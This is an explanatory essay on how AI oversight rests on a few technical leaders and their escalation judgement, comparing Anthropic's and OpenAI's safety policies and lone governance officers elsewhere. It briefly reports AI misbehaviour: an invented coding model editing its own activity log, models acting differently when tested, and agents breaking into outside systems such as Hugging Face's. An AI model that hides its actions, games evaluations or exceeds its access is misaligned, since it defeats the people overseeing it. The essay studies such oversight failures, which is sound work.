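# How AI oversight depends on individual technical leaders and on their judgement about escalation

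## AI oversight inside companies and why it comes to rest on a few people

AI oversight is an organisation's work to find, judge and limit the risks of its AI systems, and it includes the power to delay or stop them. At the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models), safety researchers, security engineers, policy staff and executives all do some of this work. But much of it depends on a few senior technical leaders, such as a head of safety or a chief scientist, who have the expertise to judge an AI risk and the formal or informal power to act on it.

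### What the work consists of

Most of the work is testing, monitoring, deciding on release and responding to incidents. Testing means running a model on standard sets of tasks and red-teaming it, where people act as attackers and try to get it to do something harmful. Monitoring continues once people are using the model, with automatic filters and staff checking for misuse and odd behaviour. Deciding on release means weighing the test results against the safeguards in place. It ends in risk acceptance, the decision that the risk left after safeguards is tolerable, so that work or release may go ahead. If something still goes wrong, staff restrict access, find the cause and write up what happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, found limited evidence on how well these practices work in the real world, partly because companies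 do so little incident reporting.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, for governance and review after the fact, and uses "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs. Regulatory texts often don't distinguish the two, and inside a company the same few people tend to do both.

Since 2023 many developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Most of the frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk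 without new protections. Each threshold comes with an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use in real time. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Someone has to apply these documents. Anthropic gives the job to a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and advises the leadership.

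### The six steps of a warning

A framework does little good unless bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to decide or act, and it involves several steps.

Take an invented engineer at an AI company. It is Thursday, and a new coding model goes out the following Tuesday. Reading through the logs of a routine test, she finds that in two runs out of three hundred the model edited the file that records its own actions. Nobody had asked it to. For this to make any difference to Tuesday, six things have to happen:

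1. Someone notices. The test software had marked both runs as passes, and on a busier day she would have skipped them.
2. She judges it serious. A bug in the test set-up could leave the same trace as a model covering its tracks.
3. She reports it. If it turns out to be the bug, she has held up her colleagues for nothing, a few days before a launch.
4. The report reaches a person with authority. Her team lead may fold it into a list of forty known issues, or the head of safety may be on a plane.
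5. That person decides. The head of safety can hold the release, ask for two more days of tests, or accept the risk.
6. Someone carries out the decision. This means cancelling the launch, and also cutting off the customers who already have early access.

An escalation path can be unreliable even when each person on it is fairly reliable, because a failure at any one step is enough to lose the warning. If each of six steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole path works about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). At 95 per cent per step, it works about 74 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. For example, where engineers are afraid to report, team leads probably soften their summaries as well.

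*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same path. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while doing so can still change the outcome. It also separates the technical question of whether anyone can stop a system from the institutional question of whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it, so a company with a working off switch can still fail at step four.

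In the example, everything after step one depends on the engineer thinking the log entry matters. This is discretionary escalation, which happens only if a person judges the matter serious enough to raise. The alternative is a defined trigger, a condition written in advance that requires escalation or a halt regardless of anyone's judgement at the time. The company could have had a rule that if a model edits its own activity log, the release waits until the head of safety signs off in writing. The engineer would then not have to decide whether the edit was sinister or worth annoying people over.

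She would still have to find the edit, and somebody would have to agree that it was an edit in the sense of the rule and not a software glitch. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their own proposals shift discretion to defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. That work takes expertise, so a company that replaces judgement with rules often finds that the same experts write the rules and decide whether they apply.

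Formal escalation routes also tend to begin with one person. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a developer. Serious concerns would go first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety. Particularly serious or unresolved concerns would then go to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to government. The later stages are for cases where the developer's own response falls short, but the developer's best chance to fix a problem early still depends on that senior employee.

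### Expertise, one expert, and one expert's discretion

Complaints that a company "relies too much on its experts" can mean quite different things.

Every AI developer has to rely on expertise, because people without it cannot interpret a log entry. Relying on one particular expert creates key-person dependence, in which a function fails or weakens badly if one or a few people leave, are absent or lose influence. A company is in this position if its head of safety is the only person who can tell a test bug from a model hiding its actions. The company may also choose to rely on that expert's discretion, letting her decide whether to hold a release with no written rule to bind her.

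Key-person dependence and individual discretion are separate problems, and a company can have one without the other. A company with six equally able reviewers has little key-person dependence, yet it may leave every decision to whichever of them is on duty. Another company may have only one person who can run its biological tests, but bind her to a rule that any score above a fixed threshold stops the release. An assessor can test for the first problem by asking what happens if the head of safety is away for a fortnight, and for the second by asking what happens if she reads the log and thinks it is fine. The problems also need different remedies, because training a second reviewer does not limit discretion, and a written rule is of little use if only one person can tell when it applies.

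### Why authority concentrates

Safety usually comes to depend on a few people without the company planning it. There are several reasons, and the plainest is that few people can interpret the evidence. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight is meaningful only where the overseer understands the system well enough to detect a failure. That generally means knowing its inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to change. They add that more review helps when reviewers miss things through human fallibility, but not when they lack the understanding to notice them. A company therefore does not improve its oversight by requiring more sign-offs from people who cannot read the logs.

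The evidence is also unusually hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then than in real use. Red-team results vary with who is on the team and what instructions they have, and a clean result does not show that the risk is low. A test report is therefore rarely enough by itself, and someone has to judge how far to trust it. Outsiders are badly placed to help because the most advanced systems often go into use inside the company first, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that far less is known about how developers make those internal decisions than about public releases.

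Good thresholds would leave less to individual judgement, but they are hard to write in advance. Older industries use numerical thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Those figures express the likelihood of harm. AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the harm it might cause, and they describe those capabilities in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, as METR quotes it, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Two competent biologists could disagree about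 whether the same test results show "meaningful" assistance, which in effect leaves the person in charge to decide what the threshold means.

The vagueness arises partly because some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant history from which to estimate a probability. Ziosi and colleagues say that structured expert judgement may be necessary where data are that sparse. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by arguing that understanding of these risks is still developing and that flexibility is useful. xAI and Magic instead rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, which are easier to apply but are only a rough proxy for danger.

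Rules written early also go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them in the series that began in February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February version stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead because the company had come to see that as "overly rigid". They also report the company's argument that its old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since crossing it would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Such a trigger leaves a great deal of power with the person who makes the declaration, even though it looks automatic on paper.

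Short deadlines also favour whoever can decide without calling a meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. In the invented example, there are two working days between the log entry and the launch, so the decision goes to the head of safety, who can be reached by phone, rather than to a committee that meets every second Wednesday. Understanding a problem can take far longer than the deadline allows. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems, about two months passed before the first signs were properly understood.

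Oversight becomes more concentrated when the same person is responsible for both a company's progress and its safety, although there is little published evidence on how common this is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of all twelve frameworks, reports that the chief executive of Cohere, which develops models for businesses, delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. Under the version of Anthropic's framework covered by the study, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a co-founder, made the final determination. People in such positions know the technology very well, which is an advantage, but because they also answer for the company's progress, they may weigh research against safety without discussing it with anyone else.

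Nothing outside the company reliably takes the decision away from them either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

### The case for leaving it to the expert

There is a serious argument for some of this concentration, because rules cover only the dangers their writers thought of, and in frontier AI those are few. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether companies commit to looking for previously unknown risks. Nine scored zero and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. If a model does something outside the listed categories, the rules don't trigger a response. The warning then depends on an experienced person who finds the behaviour strange and has enough standing to delay work on a suspicion.

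Manheim and Homewood argue that preventing failures requires either clearly defined limits or immediate human judgement about what is acceptable. They say nobody can define the limits completely when the context keeps changing or a system's scope of action is open-ended. Stelling and colleagues criticise discretionary wording but accept that it may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

People with authority also act faster when they are close to the evidence. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment because it may see a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that its business customers could not observe in time. The argument is about developers and their customers, but it also applies fairly well inside a company, where a head of safety who has spent the week reading logs knows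 things that a board member reading a two-page summary does not.

This argument supports giving experts real authority and letting them act on signs that no rule describes, but it does not support relying on only one expert. A second person who can read the logs would see the unforeseen problem just as well and might catch what the first missed. The argument also supports discretion to stop a release much more strongly than discretion to proceed with one. An expert who wrongly halts a release on a hunch has usually delayed the company by some days and cost it some money. If she wrongly approves a model that a written rule would have held back, the harm may fall on people outside the company who had no say in the decision.

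## What the written safety policies leave to named individuals

Under Anthropic's written policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) share the final decision on releasing a model. Under OpenAI's, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives advice, but the chief executive makes the final decision and can go ahead without it. The policies are fairly detailed about the paperwork before a decision, but they contain much less about how these people should decide and almost nothing about what happens when one of them is away.

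### A release decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's frontier safety framework. Version 3.4, the latest in its changelog, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A Risk Report goes through five steps:

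1. Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft.
2. Other staff advise. They look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts too. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report, but they don't have to.
3. The CEO and the RSO decide. They receive the report with the comments attached and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They also decide on any development or release plans that depend on it.
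4. The CEO and the RSO tell the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to have no financial stake in the company and to elect some of its directors.
5. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Other cleared staff receive a lightly redacted version, and the public receives a version with more removed.

The Board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. They receive the internal comments along with the report, so a director who reads both can see whether the company's own experts objected.

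Most releases don't go through these steps, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and not with each new model. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis of it. The policy has no drafting, feedback or approval steps for these analyses, but the RSO still has a general duty to approve "relevant" release decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. If the coding model in the invented example were Anthropic's and were due out on Tuesday, halfway between two Risk Reports, the RSO would be the only person the policy clearly required to approve it.

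Anthropic checks models later if only its staff use them. Once it determines that such a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it also discusses whether its decisions to put models into internal use between reports still seem reasonable, though staff may have been using those models for months by then.

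### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic lists six duties. The RSO is to:

- propose updates to the policy as needed;
- approve relevant development and release decisions, based on the risk assessments;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversee implementation, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
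- make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it.

One person, the RSO, helps write the rules, applies them to particular models, decides what they mean in doubtful cases and hears complaints about breaches. In most organisations, different people do at least some of these jobs. Staff can also report breaches to an executive outside the RSO's chain of command, and complaints about the RSO go to at least one Board member.

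The duty to interpret is probably the most powerful of the six, because so many of the policy's triggers depend on words that need interpreting. Three episodes illustrate the stakes. They come from Anthropic (2026), the company's running log of changes to the policy, and from the policy's own changelog.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. The original text had specified some placeholder tasks for testing whether models could act autonomously, and staff had replaced them with tests they considered better. Someone had chosen to read the policy as allowing this, although on another reading staff needed to change the policy first. Anthropic judged that the episode posed minimal risk, and that may well be right.

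The second episode, in February 2026, concerned a threshold for models that could automate AI research. Under the version of the policy then in force, Anthropic had to write a detailed case on the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model crossed the threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore used its discretion cautiously and published a report on sabotage risk, which its own reading of the rule did not require.

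In July 2026 Anthropic revised the same threshold again. A model now crosses it if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running, or looks set to run, at double its earlier pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Staff had asked whether it would count if overall progress were steady but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic answered that it would not, and wrote the answer into the policy. Changes to the text need the Board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, whereas a judgement call by the RSO on the same question would have needed neither approval nor consultation.

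### The exception for comparisons with competitors

Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little risk given the dangers that other companies' models already pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the CEO and the RSO cannot approve the Risk Report by themselves, and the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it.

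Requiring consent when the comparison plays a major role in a decision is a real limit on the two executives. It applies to the argument that is most tempting under commercial pressure, since a company can nearly always point to a less careful rival. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high absolute risk and relies even "partly" on the comparison, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing.

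Someone has to decide which side of that line a report falls on. The CEO and the RSO are the obvious choice, because they approve the report and the RSO interprets the policy, but they would be ruling on the limits of their own authority. A simple fix would be to let any Board member or trustee declare that the comparison played a major role. The policy already has a similar provision for redactions, where the RSO, the CEO, the Board or the Trust can each judge that the public version leaves out too much.

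### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure has more stages but requires fewer people to agree. OpenAI set it out in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, mostly in Appendix B, which covers decision-making. The framework covers severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model can reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

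1. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.
2. Staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The framework does not name the author.
3. The SAG reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming. The test scores inform this finding, but the SAG also uses "holistic judgment".
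4. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, along with how well they work and what risk is left.
5. The SAG advises. It can recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions.
6. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
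7. The Safety and Security Committee of the Board can see into the process, review decisions and demand reports from Leadership. The Board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The SAG's position is weak. Leadership appoints its members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so it can drop a difficult member without dismissing anyone. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, so the group's advice can be one person's view. OpenAI also states that Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". The SAG therefore cannot stop a release. Its members also undertake to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still limiting severe harm.

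OpenAI uses the one-year terms to bring fresh perspectives to the SAG, and it expects the chair to rotate as well. That reduces dependence on any one person, since several people should learn the job over a few years. OpenAI also documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. If Leadership overrules the group, there should at least be a record of what it advised.

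As written, the Board's power to reverse a decision is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy for ordinary releases. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the Board before a release, and it gives the SAG no way to appeal to the Board when it is overruled. The Board's committee has to ask for reports, and they come from Leadership, whose decisions it is reviewing.

OpenAI's rule on competitors is also looser than Anthropic's about who must agree. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but none involves the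 Board. Changes to the framework itself do not involve the Board either. The SAG recommends them and Leadership decides, whereas at Anthropic the Board must approve changes to the policy.

### The May 2026 document and the unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is firmer than the older text on one point. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company must also write down why it considers a risk acceptable and what could invalidate that justification.

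The document is less clear about who makes the finding. It says a model "may be approved" when the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't say who approves it. The chapter on responsibility names OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code of practice, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight of risk for EU purposes. It refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on release decisions. A regulator can therefore tell which company is responsible for a breach, but has to consult the older document to find the CEO's role.

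OpenAI lets a wider group propose changes to this second document: the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Board's safety committee and to the Irish directors "for oversight", which does not seem to require their approval.

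On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The background, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes Axios lists are stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards in development and more computing power for studying how models reason, none of which changes who makes the decisions.

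The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework it had applied. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". None of the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November announces a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the same risk areas and the same High and Critical levels. When it released the May document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the May document did not replace it.

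In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model reached it. By November it had launched two, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had not promised the update, and it did add safeguards in the meantime. Still, it made its first decisions at the most dangerous level under a text it had expected to revise first. When a text is out of date, the people applying it have to rely more on their own judgement.

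### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers are vaguer about who decides. The table compares the two policies above with four other companies' 2025 frameworks: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (unrelated to OpenAI's), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. "Appeal" here means a way for an adviser to take a rejected recommendation to someone above the decider.

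| Company and date of text | Who decides | Who advises | Appeal | Deputy | Does the decider also run research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CEO and RSO | Internal experts, usually some outsiders | None; Board and Trust normally hear afterwards | None | The CEO runs the whole company; the RSO appointed in 2024 was chief science officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | CEO or the CEO's designate | SAG | None for the SAG, though the Board may reverse a decision | The CEO may designate someone; none for the SAG chair | The CEO runs the whole company |
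| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A corporate governance body, with no individual named | Staff who prepare the safety case | None stated | None stated | Partly: the chief AGI scientist led one of the councils involved |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Executive officers | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | None stated | The officers' delegates | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | "A leadership team" | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
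| xAI, 2025 | Nobody named for releases; the company intends to give risks "owners" | None stated | None stated | None stated | Not stated |

None of the six policies gives an adviser a formal appeal. All six companies have some channel for staff concerns or legal protection for people who raise them. But such a channel is more useful to a researcher reporting that a colleague broke the rules than to an expert who thinks their bosses followed every rule and still got the risk wrong.

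Only Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks allow a delegate to act for the person who decides. This covers absences, but neither framework sets a minimum level of seniority or expertise for the delegate or requires the company to publish who the delegate was. A body such as Google DeepMind's may cope better with absences than a single officer, but its independence depends on its members. In April 2025, the company described its AGI Safety Council as led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist.

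### Absence and succession

Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but its policy does not name the person who holds it. Anthropic has no published rule on who can appoint or remove the RSO, how long the post may stay empty, or who acts when the RSO is ill. It also has no published rule for resolving disagreements between the CEO and the RSO. The natural reading is that both must agree, since the RSO's duties include approving release decisions, but the policy contains no explicit veto or tie-break.

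These gaps would matter most if the RSO left shortly before a release. If the RSO resigned on Monday, in protest or for some ordinary reason, and a release was due on Thursday, a strict reading of the policy would make the release wait for a new RSO. On a looser reading, the CEO could decide alone, or appoint somebody on Wednesday who signs on Thursday. The policy doesn't rule out any of these, and the RSO, who would normally settle a question of interpretation, would be gone.

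OpenAI is better protected against this problem. The SAG has several members, so one resignation does not empty it. OpenAI sets no minimum size, quorum or required mix of expertise for the group, but even an empty SAG would not hold up a release, because Leadership can decide without it. This is not reassuring, because it means a release never needs the SAG's consent. Anthropic's arrangement is more fragile, partly because it gives the RSO a real share of the decision.

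The SAG's chair is harder to replace at short notice in an emergency. Under OpenAI's fast track for risks that develop quickly, the SAG handles a report urgently and the chair coordinates an immediate reaction with Leadership. The chair has no named deputy. In the same April 2025 revision, the company lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming tests the model and its safeguards, but a drill might have shown what happens when nobody can reach the chair.

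OpenAI's framework also has no rule protecting the staff who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, Appendix B doesn't prevent OpenAI from disbanding the team, because it doesn't mention the team. It requires the SAG to review reports but doesn't require the company to keep a particular group of people able to write them.

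### Accountability, or the builder in charge of the check

Naming a person arguably creates accountability. If the policy makes the RSO responsible for approving releases, the RSO cannot later claim that it was somebody else's job. Staff also know whom to approach, and directors know whom to question. Meta's framework names only a "leadership team", so an outsider could not tell from it which member had pushed for a bad decision. By that standard, Anthropic does best of the six, because it has a named office with listed duties and its Board receives the experts' comments along with the decision.

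That is useful, but it mostly tells people whom to ask. Stronger accountability would require someone to judge the RSO's decisions and be able to act on bad ones. Anthropic has no published standard for judging the RSO's performance. It commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so an RSO who completed every step but badly misjudged a model would pass. The Board could act under its general powers over the company, but the policy doesn't require it to respond to what it receives.

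The less friendly reading, which has a good deal of support, is that the policies put the people who build the models in charge of checking them. Each company's CEO is responsible for its research, revenue and safety. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the RSO's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The policy doesn't prohibit this combination, although Anthropic clearly understands the problem, since its outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy has no equivalent rule for the RSO, whose decision counts for far more than a reviewer's comments.

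Leaving decisions to named individuals can be defended in the same way as relying on experts in general. A chief scientist also probably has more standing to halt a training run than an independent officer would. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 shows that insiders sometimes choose the cautious course when the rules would let them do less. OpenAI reports similar caution, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

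But builders can misjudge their own models. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The case shows that knowing a model well is not enough to make discretion safe, though one case can't show that an independent reviewer would have done better. A reviewer with less information might have made the same mistake.

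OpenAI responded by removing that particular choice. Constantin reports that the new monitoring is now mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol, even when a team is confident its model is harmless. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

The two readings don't really conflict. Naming the decider makes it clear whom to blame, and at Anthropic and OpenAI that person is also responsible for building the models. It would help more if somebody without that responsibility had to agree before a release. Anthropic requires this only when the comparison with competitors plays a major role. The rest of the time, its RSO supplies a second signature, which helps, but how much depends on whether the RSO also runs research. OpenAI doesn't require anyone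 outside Leadership to agree beforehand, and relies on the Board to reverse a bad decision afterwards. That can work if the harm builds up slowly and the company can withdraw the model. It would help little if an attacker had already used the model to break into a power company's systems.

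## Lone governance officers in organisations that use AI

Most organisations that use AI buy a chatbot, build a tool on another company's model, or use a classifier for tasks such as sorting insurance claims, rather than training frontier models. Few of them publish policies like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so the evidence on who oversees their AI comes mainly from interviews, workshops and surveys. In several of these studies, oversight falls to one governance officer or to a few "champions", staff who push for responsible AI because they care about it, whether or not it is their job. These organisations depend on individuals much as frontier developers do, but a champion usually has far less power than a Responsible Scaling Officer.

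### How one person ends up with the work

Some of the professionals who took part in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that departments in their organisations did not want responsibility for AI compliance, particularly the paperwork, and thought another department should handle it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that organisations whose business units largely run themselves often have no single escalation path for high-risk projects. A unit may deal with an incident itself and never tell the rest of the organisation.

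According to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software vendor Credo AI, large companies can split the legal, technical and risk work into several roles. Smaller companies look for one person who can do all of it.

A lone officer is still better than nobody. Fontys ICT, a Dutch school of computing, argues in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) that an institution needs either a named AI officer or a small team, because anything less leaves governance to "informal initiative". The school says a single officer offers clear accountability and applies the same criteria every time. This is a sensible argument, but it is one institution's case for its own design, and it doesn't address what happens when the officer is away.

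### One officer and a 90-minute workshop

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives the closest look at such an officer's job. Jarvers was the AI governance officer at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, which makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Although the company held international certificates for information security and AI management, its AI governance existed "primarily in the AI Governance Officer's head" and in documents that colleagues rarely used. Jarvers alone had been translating legal requirements into technical language, while everyone else worked towards product launches.

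An AI management certificate shows that a company has policies and procedures, but not how many people understand them. A customer who relied on this company's certificate would therefore have learned nothing about its key-person dependence.

The company's products did not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leadership wanted to prepare for stricter obligations. Jarvers condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues (three AI engineers, four developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes on them, which was as much time as the leadership would pay for. They split into three groups and wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what else it could do. Then the whole group placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort. Jarvers followed the results for eight weeks.

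Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the engineers had been struggling to trace errors that customers described badly, so one logging tool served both purposes. The company already met some other requirements, such as telling users they are dealing with an AI. But technical documentation and formal risk management were in the chart's low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers said documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance.

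The team gave the lowest value to good documentation and a written risk process. These would do the most to record what only one person knows, and a replacement officer would need them most.

The workshop did spread some understanding. One participant wrote afterwards of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos are frank about what stayed the same:

- The officer kept the final responsibility for compliance.
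- The developers did not learn to interpret the law, so someone still had to translate it for them.
- Nobody gained any extra time. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources.

If Jarvers had left the following week, the developers would have known more about what the company had to do, but the team would probably still have had nobody to interpret a new rule.

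The evidence comes from one small company with unusually willing leaders, and eight weeks is too short to tell whether the interest lasted. Jarvers also designed the workshop, helped run it and had a professional stake in its success. An outside co-facilitator took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company, which reduces the concern about bias somewhat. The findings about what stayed the same are more convincing than the reported improvement in attitudes, because participants may have been polite to a colleague and Jarvers had little reason to play down the results.

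### Champions and everyone else

Even a team of responsible AI (RAI) champions can end up doing the work alone. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one technology organisation during 2023. They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours in all, interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers.

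The governance team had written templates and training material, coached people through them and followed up, but the data scientists mostly did the minimum. In the project meetings the governance team was invited to, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if somebody made her. Another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

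This is a failure at the first two of the six steps of a warning, noticing a problem and judging it serious. If the people building a system are sure that it raises no concerns, they have nothing to report, and the champions must find every problem themselves in projects they know less well. Hiring more champions would help a little, but they would still be outside the project teams. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People had heard so much about race and gender bias that they thought a project involving neither was safe, and they overlooked privacy and physical safety. The findings rest on the researchers' notes, because the organisation did not allow recording, and they may not apply to other organisations.

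The researchers then tested a remedy on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions. Participants looked for possible harms in their own projects, first unaided and then with the help of short AI-written stories. One group read ordinary stories of harm, and a second group read more surprising, concrete and severe ones. The second group spent about ten times as long on the task as the first and found five times as many new categories of harm.

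Every participant did the unaided task first, so practice or tiredness could distort comparisons with it, but not the comparison between the two kinds of story. People may also try harder when a researcher is listening to them think aloud. Still, the experiment suggests that the indifference can change. The start-up's developers also took governance more seriously once they saw what it did for users or for their own work. Neither result shows that the effect lasts, and developers who notice a harm still need someone to report it to.

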